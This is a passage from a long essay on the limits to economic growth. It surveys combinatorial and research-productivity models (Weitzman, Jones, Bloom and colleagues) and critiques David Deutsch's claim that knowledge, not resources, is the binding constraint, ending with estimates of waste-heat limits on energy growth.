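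If a child's chemistry set has 30 jars, and each jar is either in the mixture or not, there are $2^{30}$ possible recipes, or about 1.07 billion. If the child can also choose how much to take from each jar, in whole milligrams from 0 to 999, there are $1{,}000^{30}$, or $10^{90}$. Astronomers estimate that the observable universe contains roughly $10^{80}$ atoms.

So people will not run out of things to try, but trying them takes time. A child who tested one mixture every minute, day and night, would need about 2,000 years to test all 1.07 billion of the simpler ones.

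Harvard economist Martin Weitzman built a growth model around this difficulty. In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), new ideas come from combining existing ones, much as a plant breeder crosses two varieties to get a third. Every pairing needs research before anyone knows whether it is any good.

A hypothetical breeding station has 100 varieties, and one cross in a hundred yields a useful new variety. In each round, the breeders test every pair they haven't tried before.

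| Round | Varieties at the start | Crosses to test | New varieties |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 4,950 | 50 |
| 2 | 150 | 6,225 | 62 |
| 3 | 212 | 11,191 | 112 |
| 4 | 324 | 29,960 | 300 |
| 5 | 624 | 142,050 | 1,420 |

Growth speeds up, but by the fifth round the station has about six times as many varieties and 29 times as many crosses to test. If it could never run more than 4,950 tests a round, it would gain about 50 varieties each time, which is growth of 50 percent in the first round, 5 percent once it has 1,000 varieties, and less and less after that.

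Weitzman concluded that the ultimate limit to growth is "our ability to process an abundance of potentially new ideas into usable form", not the generation of ideas. Processing ideas takes trained people, greenhouses and electricity. A shortage of knowledge can therefore be partly a shortage of ordinary inputs, so knowledge and resources are not entirely separate limits on growth.

The pattern can arise without careful planning by researchers. *Taking a stab at some psychohistory*, a blog post on the long history of technology, describes a 2019 model by Roger Koppl and colleagues in which people combine things more or less at random. Growth in the model is also very slow for a long time and then fast.

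### Chicken ice cream

When Romer presented his combinatorial calculations at an early seminar, the economist George Akerlof reportedly objected that most of the combinations must be "like chicken ice cream". The Stanford economist Charles Jones later built a model in which good recipes are rare, as Akerlof suspected.

In Jones's model, each recipe's productivity is a random draw, and people use only the best recipe they have found. After $K$ recipes, the chance that the next one beats them all is about 1 in $K$, because each recipe is equally likely to be the best. Similarly, in a stable climate, any of the past thousand days is equally likely to have been the hottest.

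How much the record improves depends on how quickly very good recipes become rare. Suppose the chance that a recipe's productivity exceeds $x$ is $e^{-x}$. The best of $K$ recipes typically has a productivity near the $x$ at which $K e^{-x} = 1$, or $x = \ln K$. With $N$ ingredients there are $2^N$ recipes, so the best productivity is about $N \ln 2$.

| Ingredients | Recipes | Chance that the next is the best yet | Typical best productivity |
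|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 1 in a thousand | 6.9 |
| 20 | 1 million | 1 in a million | 13.9 |
| 40 | 1.1 trillion | 1 in a trillion | 27.7 |
| 80 | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 1 in 10²⁴ | 55.5 |

Doubling the number of ingredients squares the number of recipes but only doubles the productivity of the best one, because good recipes are rare. Productivity therefore grows at the same percentage rate as the number of ingredients.

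The result depends on the shape of the distribution. With a bell curve, productivity grows half as fast as the number of ingredients. With the Gompertz distribution, which demographers use for human lifespans, good recipes become rare so quickly that productivity rises by only a constant amount each period. If the distribution has a maximum, so does productivity. The productivity of untried recipes is unknown, so we cannot tell from the model which case we are in.

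Jones also leaves out Weitzman's bottleneck. Adding a forty-first ingredient to forty creates more than a trillion new recipes, and Jones assumes that researchers learn the value of every one.

### From the number of researchers to the growth of income

The remaining question in Jones's model is how fast researchers can add ingredients. His answer goes back to an objection he made to Romer in 1995. In Romer's equation, doubling the number of researchers doubles the growth rate. But the number of American researchers had risen enormously, while growth in income per person had stayed roughly the same.

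Jones replaced Romer's equation with

$$\dot A = \alpha R^{\lambda} A^{\phi}, \qquad \phi < 1$$

where $R$ is the number of researchers and $\alpha$ is a constant. If $\lambda$ is below 1, researchers get in each other's way, for example because two laboratories make the same discovery. A positive $\phi$ means that existing knowledge helps people find more, and a negative one means that earlier researchers have already taken the easy discoveries. Romer's equation is the special case in which both exponents equal 1.

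The growth rate now follows in a few steps.

1. Divide by $A$, so that the growth rate is $\alpha R^{\lambda} / A^{1-\phi}$.
2. For this to stay constant, the top and bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate.
3. If researchers increase at a rate $g_R$ and knowledge at a rate $g_A$, the top grows at $\lambda g_R$ and the bottom at $(1-\phi) g_A$.
4. Setting these equal gives $g_A = \lambda g_R / (1-\phi)$.

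In the simplest version, income per person grows at the same rate as $A$. A country can raise $g_R$ for a long time by moving more of its people into research, but only until everyone is a researcher. In the long run, therefore, $g_R$ cannot exceed the growth rate of the population, and steady growth in income per person requires a growing population.

If the number of researchers stops growing, the growth rate falls towards zero, but knowledge still increases. In a hypothetical case with $\lambda = 1$ and $1-\phi = 3$, productivity starts out growing at 1 percent a year.

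| Number of researchers | Productivity after 100 years | After 500 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 3 percent a year | 2.72 | 148 | no ceiling |
| Stays constant | 1.59 | 2.52 | no ceiling |
| Shrinks by 0.5 percent a year | 1.50 | 1.87 | 1.91 |

(Productivity is a multiple of its starting value.)

If the number of researchers stays constant, productivity grows without limit, but it takes 233 years to double and 2,100 years to quadruple. If the number shrinks steadily, the total amount of future research is finite and productivity never doubles. Income per person then has a ceiling, even with no shortage of matter or energy.

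### Measuring research productivity

In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) tested Romer's assumption directly. They defined research productivity as the growth rate of productivity divided by the number of researchers. If Romer was right, this ratio should stay constant.

They calculated their "effective number of researchers" from research spending rather than a headcount, dividing that spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. The OECD explains that the result is the number of scientists the money could have hired if none of it had been spent on equipment.

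Bloom and colleagues compared growth in total factor productivity for the United States as a whole with spending on research, software, books, films and similar products. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, research effort rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Most of that fall comes from the rise in effort, since growth in total factor productivity fell by a little less than half.

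National figures could mislead if the number of products was also growing. If twice as many researchers worked on twice as many products, each product would have the same number of researchers as before and might still be improving just as fast. The economists therefore also looked at individual products.

The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. The paper adds up the research spending of 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, and uses patents to estimate how much of it concerned chips. From 1971 to 2014 the number of transistors on a chip grew at a steady rate of about 35 percent a year, while research effort rose by a factor of 18. Research productivity therefore fell by the same factor, or 6.8 percent a year.

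Other ways of counting gave declines ranging from 8-fold, which is still large, to 352-fold. The 352-fold figure covers only Intel and AMD, which were young companies in 1971. Intel then accounted for 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending, so the figure reflects the two firms' growth more than the difficulty of improving chips.

Research productivity also fell by about 5 percent a year in raising crop yields and at a similar rate in reducing deaths from cancer and heart disease. It fell in more than 85 percent of the firms in a separate sample.

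### Disputes over the measure

Part of the disagreement is about how to measure progress. *Should-Read*, a note on the economics website Equitable Growth, questions whether steady percentage growth should be the benchmark. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about 3 million. In absolute terms, each effective researcher was adding more than 160,000 times as many transistors a year at the end as at the start. Bloom and colleagues acknowledged that a more accurate title for their paper might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" Percentage growth is the right measure for asking whether economies can keep growing at 2 percent, but not for deciding whether inventors have run out of improvements.

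In *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function*, Growiec, McAdam and Mućk estimated how American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 depended on researchers and research equipment. The elasticity of substitution between the two was 0.7 to 0.8, so extra researchers are a poor substitute for missing equipment. Output per researcher rose by about 1 percent a year, and they concluded that research capital had become the scarce input. This resembles Weitzman's bottleneck, and it would mean that a physical input limits the supply of ideas.

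Kenny (2023), in *The Ultimate Resource is Peaking*, doubts that equipment matters so much. He cites a study by the economist Fabian Waldinger, who compared German university departments that lost scientists to Nazi dismissals with those that lost buildings to wartime bombing. Losing buildings did small and temporary damage to research, while losing scientists did large and lasting damage.

Bloom and colleagues also assumed that each idea spreads at once and lasts forever. New wheat varieties take years to reach farmers and eventually succumb to new pests. Kenny reports that in 2022 Julian Alston and Philip Pardey found no decline in research productivity in American wheat once the model allowed for such delays and losses. But Kenny notes that if ideas wear out, a fixed number of researchers may eventually spend all their time replacing old ones.

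In *The Rising Returns to R&D*, Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) ask why managers have increased their research budgets if research productivity in private firms is falling by 8 to 10 percent a year. Using census data on American manufacturers from 1976 to 2018, they found that the return on an extra dollar of research had roughly doubled. They also found that innovations were becoming obsolete faster, because rivals' research had improved too. A phone maker's research can be profitable and still add little to national output if most of its gains come from making another firm's phones obsolete. Rising returns for firms are therefore compatible with falling research productivity in the economy as a whole.

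*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) challenges Bloom and colleagues most directly. Bloom and colleagues inferred ideas from growth in the national figures, while Fort and colleagues counted patents for all American firms with employees from 1977 to 2021. Patents per dollar of research rose, as did "breakthrough" patents per dollar, meaning patents whose wording differs from earlier ones but resembles later ones. When a firm raised its research spending by 10 percent, its patents rose by about 2.6 percent at the start of the period and 4.8 percent near the end.

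They also found that firms with more new patents grew faster, and that this link had not weakened. Something else was slowing growth, especially after 2002. *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find*, an article in the magazine Asterisk, attributes the slowdown to markets, where less productive firms have been gaining share from more productive ones.

This is good evidence that we can't tell from growth figures alone how many ideas people are having, but it is weaker evidence against Jones. His recipe model implies that the number of useful new ideas must keep rising, because each one adds a smaller percentage to productivity, and he cites the growth in patents as support. Asterisk also reports that the stock-market value of the average patent has fallen. The magazine presents this as a sign of failing markets, but we would also expect the same fall if the typical idea had become less important.

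Bloom and colleagues themselves estimate that research productivity in the whole economy fell by a factor of only 1.7 between the 1980s and the 2000s. Most of the 41-fold decline came earlier, before Fort and colleagues' patent data begin.

Researchers who study science have had a similar debate about citations. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported that papers and patents had become less disruptive. A paper scores as disruptive if later papers cite it without also citing the work it built on. *Maybe scientific progress isn't slowing after all*, a news article, describes an objection by Alexander Petersen and colleagues that reference lists have grown longer, which lowers the average score even if science hasn't changed. *Is science really running out of disruption?* (2026) discusses a further reassessment by Jens Newig and thirteen co-authors. The disruption score is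 therefore a poor basis for claiming that ideas are running out, but the economic figures do not depend on it.

### A scarce input, or a limited one?

Nobody in these disputes denies that American research effort has grown much faster than the rate of productivity growth. Anyone who thinks a lack of knowledge limits economic growth can cite this as evidence that knowledge is scarce. Firms and governments keep spending more on research, presumably because they expect more knowledge to raise output.

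The same figures count against the belief that knowledge will always arrive as fast as people need it. If each further percent of growth takes more research than the last, ideas are a bit like copper, which miners dig from the richest ore first. But in Jones's equation, ideas run out only if research itself dwindles.

Rising research effort also does not show that knowledge is the binding constraint, because studies of research spending do not measure what extra energy or copper would add to output.

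A physical limit can show up in the data as falling research productivity. The engine from the furnace example can never turn more than 62.5 percent of its heat into work. Engineers who raise its efficiency from 30 to 60 percent double its output, but their successors can add at most about another 4 percent. A statistician who saw only the spending and the output would mistake this physical limit for ideas becoming harder to find.

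When a line of research is exhausted, researchers can move to another problem. Kenny gives the example of fertiliser, which farmers once got from bird droppings on remote islands. A chemical process for making fertiliser from nitrogen in the air eased the shortage, rather than a better way to mine droppings. Figures for the whole economy should show whether such moves can continue to make up for exhausted lines of research, and there Bloom and colleagues still found a large fall in research productivity.

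### The supply of people

If growth depends on the number of researchers, it also depends on the number of people who could become researchers. Simon called human ingenuity the ultimate resource, and he noticed that by his own test it was becoming scarcer, because wages were rising worldwide. Kenny, an economist at the Center for Global Development in Washington, argues that the supply of this resource is close to its peak.

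More children were born in 2012 than in any other year up to the time he wrote. In the United Nations forecasts he used, the population aged 20 to 64 in high-income and upper-middle-income countries peaks at 2.31 billion in 2027 and falls by 209 million by 2050. China, the United States, Japan, South Korea and Germany accounted for 93 percent of the patent applications that people filed in their own countries in 2020. Together, these five countries are forecast to lose 184 million people of working age between 2020 and 2050. The world's working-age population is forecast to peak by the 2070s.

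Education has made up for much of this so far. The number of working-age people with some education beyond secondary school rose from 28 million in 1950 to 840 million in 2020. It doubled between 2000 and 2020, but Kenny expects it to rise only 58 percent by 2040.

Researchers also need longer before they can contribute something new. The age at which American inventors obtain their first patent has been rising by 0.6 years a decade. Patenting peaks in the early forties, so a later start leaves fewer productive years, and an ageing population has a smaller share of people in those years. Research teams have also grown. Ernest Rutherford was the sole author of his 1911 paper on the atomic nucleus, while the two papers announcing the Higgs particle had about 2,000 authors between them.

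Kenny expects progress to slow rather than stop, and he thinks a world of ten billion people living well with slowly improving technology would be no disaster. Whether progress only slows depends on how many people do research. Productivity has no ceiling if that number levels off (the middle row of the table above), but it approaches one if the number shrinks steadily for centuries.

A falling population does not yet have to mean fewer researchers, because only a small share of people do research. Kenny's main remedy is to give more people the chance to do it by reducing discrimination around the world. He also mentions artificial intelligence, which could make research depend less on the birth rate.

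In Abbot and Malani's model, a larger population produces more innovation but also uses more energy, and so produces more waste heat. Either faster or slower population growth can greatly delay the date when heat limits the economy. Across the values they consider plausible, that date is a few hundred years away or never comes, depending partly on how quickly new ideas become harder to find.

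## 2005 to 2023: Deutsch's argument that knowledge is the limiting factor

Romer, Jones and Bloom asked how fast researchers create knowledge and how much it adds to output. David Deutsch, a physicist, asks what people could do with the right knowledge, however long it took to get. His answer is anything that the laws of physics allow. Economic figures can't confirm or refute that answer, so it has to be judged by the argument for it.

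### A colony between the galaxies

In his 2005 talk, Deutsch said that people need matter, energy and evidence to keep creating knowledge. They need matter because thinking is a kind of computation, and nobody knows how to make a computer without it. Building the computer takes energy, and people need evidence to choose between rival explanations. Earth has plenty of all three. For example, the evidence for Newton's law of gravity had been falling on every square metre of the planet for billions of years before anyone used it.

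Deutsch then chose a far worse place, a typical point in the universe, which is nowhere near a galaxy. The temperature there is less than three degrees above absolute zero, and the gas is less than a millionth as dense as the best vacuum laboratories could make at the time. Someone looking straight at the nearest star when it exploded would see nothing.

Deutsch estimates that even in intergalactic space, a cube the size of the solar system contains a million tons of matter, mostly hydrogen. Colonists could fuse the hydrogen into heavier elements to build a space station, and the fusion would also supply their power. They could gather scientific evidence by using telescopes to observe galaxies in every direction. Field biology would be the hardest science, because a return trip to the nearest planet with life would take several hundred million years.

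Nobody knows how to build such a colony. Deutsch argues that no law of physics forbids it, so only knowledge is missing. If people could live there, they could live almost anywhere, including on a badly polluted Earth.

A supernova a few light years away would kill everyone, and Deutsch said that survival depends on "whether we create the relevant knowledge in time". So even in the talk, how quickly people gain knowledge mattered as well as whether they can gain it.

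### The argument step by step

Deutsch expanded the talk into a book, *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Taken together, the two contain roughly this argument:

1. Every physical transformation is either forbidden by the laws of nature or achievable with the right knowledge.
2. People can explain anything that has an explanation, so no kind of knowledge is permanently beyond them.
3. To go on creating knowledge, they need matter, energy and evidence.
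4. Almost every place in the universe has enough of all three.
5. Therefore, when people can't do something that physics allows, what they lack is knowledge.
6. Therefore knowledge limits progress, and resources do not.

In *Constructor Theory*, Deutsch (2012) defends the opening premise as follows. If an obstacle would block a transformation no matter what anyone knew, then it would be a law of nature that nobody can overcome that obstacle, and the transformation would be forbidden. Knowledge could remove any other obstacle.

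Deutsch's argument is hard to fault, but it relies on a very broad meaning of "law of nature". If no civilisation could hold together long enough to settle the space between galaxies, and this were no accident, Deutsch would have to call it a law of nature, although no physics textbook contains it. So we can't tell whether people will achieve something just by checking that the known laws of physics allow it.

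The full wording of the premise, which Eliason quotes in his notes, *The Beginning of Infinity by David Deutsch*, also limits it to transformations that someone performs "in a given time with given resources". The bakery with 100 kilograms of flour cannot bake 300 loaves that each contain half a kilogram, whatever the baker knows. In Deutsch's scheme, a shortage of flour can therefore count as a law of nature forbidding the task.

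So someone who believes in strict limits on resources can accept the premise. Step 5 is also true if "something that physics allows" means a task for which the materials and energy are available. Step 6 does not follow, because people may want more than the available materials and energy allow.

### What "possible" means in constructor theory

Constructor theory is Deutsch's attempt to restate physics. Physicists usually start from the state of a system and work out what will happen to it. Deutsch asks instead which transformations are possible to cause, which are impossible, and why. He calls a transformation a task. A constructor is anything that can perform a task and remain able to perform it again. A catalyst is one example, and a car factory is an approximate one.

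No real factory is perfect, so Deutsch defines "possible" in terms of approximations. A task is possible if the laws of nature set no limit, short of perfection, on how accurately something could perform it or how well that thing could keep its ability to do so. *Constructor theory of time* (2025) uses essentially the same definition.

The description of a task must include everything the task uses up and all the waste it leaves. A machine that stops when its battery runs down is not a constructor, because it can't keep doing its job. The machine without the battery may be a constructor if we count a charged battery among the inputs.

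Deutsch's own example is making gold from hydrogen. To turn a mass $m$ of hydrogen into a larger mass $M$ of gold, one needs energy of at least

$$E = (M - m)c^2$$

where $c$ is the speed of light. Making two kilograms of gold from one kilogram of hydrogen therefore takes at least 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, about as much as the whole world uses in 80 minutes. With less energy than that, the task is impossible for anyone.

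The second law of thermodynamics has a similar place in the theory. *Constructor Theory of Thermodynamics* (2016) states it as a law that certain tasks are impossible. People can turn work entirely into heat, for instance, but no constructor could turn heat entirely into work. Deutsch thus accepts the physical laws that Georgescu-Roegen and Murphy rely on.

Deutsch's definition of "possible" covers accuracy and durability but leaves out much of what an economist would want to know, such as how many cars the factory makes in a year and what each one costs. If people can't perform a task because they lack the knowledge or the wealth, Deutsch calls the obstacle "parochial" and still counts the task as possible. Generating electricity therefore counts as possible for a village that has none because it can't afford a power station.

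Deutsch calls tasks that include finding the raw materials and building the machine "pharaonic", after the biblical pharaoh who made his slaves gather their own materials for bricks. He writes that whether a pharaonic task is possible depends partly on local conditions. Economic growth is a pharaonic task because an economy has to find its own materials and build its own machines. This is therefore compatible with the ecological economists' view that growth depends on what is within reach.

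### Wealth that is not a number

In 2012 Deutsch defined knowledge as information that tends to keep itself in existence once it has a physical form in a suitable environment. A gene does this by helping to build an organism that copies it, and a good idea does it by surviving criticism and tests. In an interview with the investor Naval Ravikant, *The Deutsch Files II* (2024), he said more simply that knowledge is information that a physical transformation needs in order to happen. He knows of only two things that create it, evolution and human thought.

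Deutsch defines wealth as the set of transformations that a person or society could bring about without creating new knowledge. Because wealth in this sense is a set rather than a number, it often can't be ranked. Mozart knew how to write music and Nathan Rothschild knew how to run a bank, so each could do things the other could not, and neither was richer in this sense. One society is clearly richer than another only if it can do everything the other can and more.

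Wealth in this sense and GDP can each rise while the other stays the same. If doctors learn to cure a disease that nobody in their country has, the country can do something new but produces nothing extra. If half-idle bakeries start selling more of the same bread, GDP rises although nobody can do anything new. Deutsch doesn't claim that wealth is GDP, and an argument that his kind of wealth can grow forever would not show that GDP can.

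In the 2012 paper, Deutsch also concedes a limit that he doesn't mention in his talk. He writes that wealth has always consisted basically of knowledge, but that the "relatively fixed installations" people use to harness natural resources have limited it so far. For example, a country may know how to build a dam and still have too few dams. He expects this limit to disappear once people have a universal constructor, a machine that they could program to perform any possible task, including building other machines. Nobody has built one, so for now Deutsch's own account includes limits on wealth other than knowledge.

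### The attack on "Spaceship Earth"

*The Beginning of Infinity* argues in part against comparing Earth to a spaceship. In this comparison, living things and their surroundings form a life-support system with a fixed capacity. If the passengers become too numerous or wasteful, the system fails and they have nowhere else to go.

Deutsch replies that the planet never supported people very well. In a passage that Kagach quotes in *The Beginning of Infinity Handbook*, a reader's guide to the book, Deutsch points out that a winter night in Oxfordshire can kill anyone without clothes or shelter. People survive there because they built houses, farms, hospitals, an electrical grid and sewers. Even the Great Rift Valley in Africa, where humans evolved, had predators, parasites and unsafe water. Perhaps 99.9 percent of all species that ever lived have died out.

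This is a good argument against treating Earth's capacity as a fixed number of people, since the same hectare feeds more people when farmers know more. It is a weaker argument against worrying about damage to the biosphere, because farms still need soil, rain and a tolerable climate. Perhaps people could learn to replace all of these, as the colonists between the galaxies would have to, but for now they depend on nature for them.

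Deutsch also rejects sustainability as a goal. He argues that problems are inevitable and many are impossible to foresee, so a society that tries to keep living in the same way will eventually meet one it doesn't know how to solve. He prefers a journey on which every step is "unsustainable until it is redeemed by the next". The physicist Howard Barnum, reviewing *The Beginning of Infinity* in Physics Today (2012), wrote that Deutsch sees sustainability as aiming at a stasis that will lead to death.

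That objection applies to a society that stops learning, but people in Daly's steady-state economy could still do research and use it to prepare for asteroids and new diseases. To rule out Daly's proposal, Deutsch would need to show that knowledge can't keep growing unless material consumption grows too. His own example of a colony of scientists living on a fixed supply of hydrogen suggests that knowledge can keep growing without higher consumption.

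Deutsch reasons the same way about climate change. In the 2005 talk he complained that governments were concentrating on cutting emissions, while research on cooling the planet or living with higher temperatures remained on the fringe. Years later, in *The Infinite Optimism of Physicist David Deutsch*, an exchange with the science journalist John Horgan, he called worries about resource depletion "fundamentally flawed" and those about climate change "fundamentally misdirected". He ranked cutting carbon dioxide third among the responses, after geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) and measures to protect people from the effects of climate change.

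Deutsch uses "optimism" to mean the theory that all evils come from a lack of knowledge and that people can attain the knowledge they lack. He does not mean that progress is inevitable. He told Naval Ravikant that believing so is "very dangerous" because people then ignore dangers. Athens and Florence each had a period of rapid progress that ended, and he thinks the same could happen again.

### Are there things people could never understand?

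If some useful knowledge were permanently beyond human minds, people could fail at a task that physics allows. The astronomer Martin Rees has suggested that there may be parts of reality human brains can't grasp, just as a chimpanzee can't understand quantum theory.

Horgan took Rees's side in a post for Scientific American, *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* He argued that natural selection shaped people to reproduce, not to understand black holes. He thought science was already running into cognitive, physical and economic limits. In his view, even most physicists use quantum mechanics because it works, not because it makes sense to them.

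Deutsch answered Rees in *David Deutsch*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. A general-purpose computer can run any program that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. Deutsch holds that the brain is such a computer, so an alien's brain could be faster than a human one or have more memory, but people could add speed and memory to their own. If the alien understood something by means of a special brain part, that part would only be sending signals and adjusting chemicals, and an artificial device attached to a human brain could do the same.

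This is a strong reply to the claim that human brains are the wrong kind of machine. But a computer that can run every program may still never find the one that solves a given problem. Deutsch agreed with Ravikant that nobody yet understands creativity, so his belief that human creativity has no bounds is a conjecture. Horgan can't prove the opposite, since nobody could give an example of an idea that is beyond everyone.

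Memory raises a different difficulty because every real brain and computer has a limited amount, unlike the universal computer of mathematical theory. Patel doubted that people could easily expand the memory and speed of their brains. Even if they can, more memory takes more matter. Deutsch agrees, writing in *The Beginning of Infinity* that an open-ended stream of knowledge needs "an ongoing supply" of matter, partly to store the new knowledge.

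A million tons of hydrogen contains about 6 × 10³⁵ atoms. Suppose the colonists could store one bit of information, a single 0 or 1, on each atom. If they doubled their library every 30 years, they would run out of atoms after about 3,600 years, even if they started with a single bit.

They could keep learning even then by replacing a poor theory with a better one of the same length. The number of different libraries they could store is finite but far too large to write out. Knowledge can therefore grow without end only if the supply of matter is endless, though a colony might never notice the limit.

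### How long the hydrogen would last

Energy is a more pressing limit for the colony, and we can estimate it from Deutsch's figure.

1. A million tons is a billion kilograms.
2. Fusing hydrogen into helium turns about 0.7 percent of its mass into energy, so by $E = mc^2$ the whole supply would yield about 6 × 10²³ joules.
3. The world uses about 18 trillion watts, or 5.7 × 10²⁰ joules a year.
4. At that rate, the hydrogen would last roughly 1,000 years.

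If energy use instead grows at a rate $r$, a supply that would have lasted $T$ years at the starting rate lasts

$$t = \frac{\ln(1 + rT)}{r}$$

years. With $r$ = 2.3 percent and $T$ = 1,050 years, this comes to about 140 years.

A colony of scientists would need far less than the whole world does. The table includes a colony of 10,000 people who use 10 kilowatts each, about as much as an average American. It also includes a larger supply, because in the book Deutsch says that the cube contains "over a billion tonnes" and not a million. (A cube ten times as wide has a thousand times the volume.)

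| Who uses the energy | A million tons lasts | A billion tons lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Today's world, constant use | 1,000 years | 1 million years |
| Today's world, use growing 2.3 percent a year | 140 years | 440 years |
| 10,000 people, constant use | 190 million years | 190 billion years |
| 10,000 people, use growing 2.3 percent a year | 660 years | 970 years |

The colony could do research for longer than mammals have dominated the Earth if its energy use stayed constant, but if its energy use grew, the hydrogen would run out in less than seven centuries. A thousand times as much hydrogen would last only 300 years longer. As the fuel ran out, hydrogen would become the binding constraint, and another discovery in pure mathematics would do little to help.

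Gathering the fuel would be hard too. The 10,000 colonists need only about 5 kilograms of hydrogen a year, but if the cube is as wide as Neptune's orbit and contains a million tons, that much is spread through a region 16 million kilometres across, about 40 times the distance to the Moon. Deutsch acknowledges in the book that collecting such thin gas is far beyond present technology. The hydrogen would be useless as fuel if collecting it took more energy than fusing it released.

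None of this refutes what Deutsch said in the talk, which was about the open-ended creation of knowledge, not rising energy use. His example makes a good case that a small, steady supply of energy could support research for an extremely long time, but it doesn't support the idea that a society with enough knowledge could keep increasing its energy use. The colonists could move to the next cube when the first was empty, but then their growth would depend on how fast they could travel.

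### "We will never run out of resources"

Deutsch applied his argument directly to the economy in July 2023, in a Wall Street Journal article with Marian Tupy, a co-author of the book *Superabundance*. *We Will Never Run Out of Resources* (Tupy and Deutsch, 2023) opens with the historical record. Since 1800, the world's population has grown eightfold and living standards have reached their highest level ever. In that time, the world has not run out of a single metal or mineral, and most resources have become cheaper relative to income.

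Their explanation begins with the forces Simon described. Geologists have surveyed only a fraction of Earth's crust, so there is more to find. Manufacturers also learn to use less material. An aluminium can weighed close to 3 ounces in the late 1950s and now weighs less than half an ounce. A smartphone replaces maps, cameras, radios and alarm clocks, and hotels no longer need a copper cable in every room to connect guests to the internet.

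People also switch materials. Tupy and Deutsch give the example of spermaceti, a wax from the heads of sperm whales that was once used in candles. Electric light replaced it long before the whales ran out. They expect something similar for batteries, where sodium, which is far more plentiful, could replace lithium. Their whale example leaves out kerosene, a lamp fuel made from petroleum that became common before electric light, so demand first moved from one limited resource to another.

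On recycling, they point out that nearly all the atoms people have ever used are still on Earth. During the Second World War, the American atomic bomb project borrowed 14,000 tons of silver from the Treasury to make wire for its electromagnets, and later returned almost all of it. This shows that using a metal need not consume it. But this is about the easiest case of recycling, since the silver was valuable and stayed in large pieces in known places. Scattered metal is much harder to recover.

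Tupy and Deutsch then address the objection that growth can't continue forever on a planet with a finite number of atoms. They reply that the objection applies only to a time when people are mining Earth's core and draining its oceans, which is too distant to matter for present policy. They expect people to get atoms and energy from asteroids and other planets long before then.

People might also make the elements they need. Ernest Rutherford turned nitrogen into oxygen in 1919, and many smoke detectors contain americium, an artificial element. Physicists have made gold from lead, though the process takes far too much energy to compete with mining. With cheap fusion power, people could one day make any element from hydrogen, which is abundant in seawater.

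The article's central claim is that today "the bottleneck isn't physical resources but knowledge of how to use them". Tupy and Deutsch count both scientific theory and practical engineering as knowledge. They write that the only bottleneck in the future will be the rate at which people create new knowledge, and that "nothing prevents us from improving that rate too".

Their examples show that knowledge has eased many shortages, but they don't show that it would pass the small-increase test for a binding constraint today. The remark that nothing prevents faster progress is true if it means that no known law of physics prevents it. But Bloom and colleagues measured a fall in research productivity, which suggests that something has made faster progress hard.

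Olivia Nater (2023) of Population Connection, an American group that campaigns for slower population growth, wrote a reply that the newspaper did not publish. She argued that if more people meant more solutions, a world of 8 billion would not be facing the worst environmental crises in history. She wrote that people use renewable resources 1.7 times as fast as the planet regenerates them. As easily reached fuels and minerals run out, companies must dig deeper, which she said is neither cheaper nor cleaner. She also cited a Massachusetts Institute of Technology study finding that rising demand outstrips gains in efficiency.

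Her point about population is weak, because more people can solve more problems as well as create more. Her claim that extraction is not getting cheaper is too simple, since the real prices of the metals in Simon's bet showed no steady trend over a century. The 1.7 figure includes the land that would be needed to absorb carbon dioxide emissions, so part of the overshoot comes from waste rather than from harvesting fish or timber.

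Nater's argument is stronger for living things, such as those on the ocean floor, where she warns that mining would do serious damage. When a species dies out, its atoms remain on Earth, but nobody can recycle them into the species. By Deutsch's own definition, its genes contained knowledge, so an extinction can destroy knowledge that people might have used.

The article also conflicts with Deutsch's philosophy. In *The Beginning of Infinity* he accused Thomas Malthus, who in 1798 predicted that population would outrun the food supply, of "blind prophecy", because Malthus could not have known what people would discover later. By the same reasoning, nobody can know that the discoveries an economy needs will come in time. Yet Tupy and Deutsch write that people "will develop the technological sophistication" to mine asteroids before useful atoms on Earth run out. Barnum made a related complaint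 about the book's treatment of quantum theory. He thought Deutsch was too sure of some of his own conclusions, given his insistence that even our best theories may be wrong.

Tupy and Deutsch expect solar panels to supply as much energy as people want, but they name a physical problem that more resources would not solve, which is "getting rid of waste heat by radiating it into space". Better panels would not help, because the energy they supplied would still end up as heat. Engineers can get more out of each joule and might move some industry off the planet, but they can't change the law of physics that limits how much heat a surface can radiate at a given temperature. How soon that law would restrict people depends on how fast their energy use grows.

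## 2011 to 2025: how long energy use can grow, on Earth and beyond

Waste heat was the only physical problem that Tupy and Deutsch expected to remain even with more resources. Physicists have worked out how soon it would matter if energy use kept growing. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (Balbi and Lingam, 2024) traces the idea to the Soviet climate scientist Mikhail Budyko, who wrote in 1969 that the heat people produce would be comparable with the heat from the Sun in less than two hundred years. Murphy published the best-known version in 2011 in *Galactic-Scale Energy*, a post on Do the Math, and again in *Nature Physics* in 2022.

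### From 18 trillion watts to the boiling point

Murphy assumes that energy use grows from today's 18 trillion watts by 2.3 percent a year, or tenfold a century. He then asks how hot Earth must become to get rid of the resulting heat.

A planet's temperature settles where the heat it gives off equals the heat it takes in. Averaged over Earth's whole surface, sunlight supplies about 240 watts per square metre, after clouds, ice and ground have reflected 29 percent of it back into space. If waste heat adds another $q$ watts per square metre, then

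$$240 + q = \sigma T^4$$

The right-hand side is the Stefan-Boltzmann law, which gives the heat that a surface radiates at $T$ kelvin. The constant $\sigma$ is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. With no waste heat, $T$ is 255 kelvin, or −18°C. The real average is about 15°C, because greenhouse gases (mostly water vapour) slow the escape of heat. Murphy adds the 33-degree difference to the answer.

| Years from now | Energy use (terawatts) | Waste heat per square metre | Average temperature |
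|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18 | 0.035 watts | 15.0 °C |
| 100 | 180 | 0.35 watts | 15.1 °C |
| 200 | 1,800 | 3.5 watts | 16 °C |
| 300 | 18,000 | 35 watts | 24 °C |
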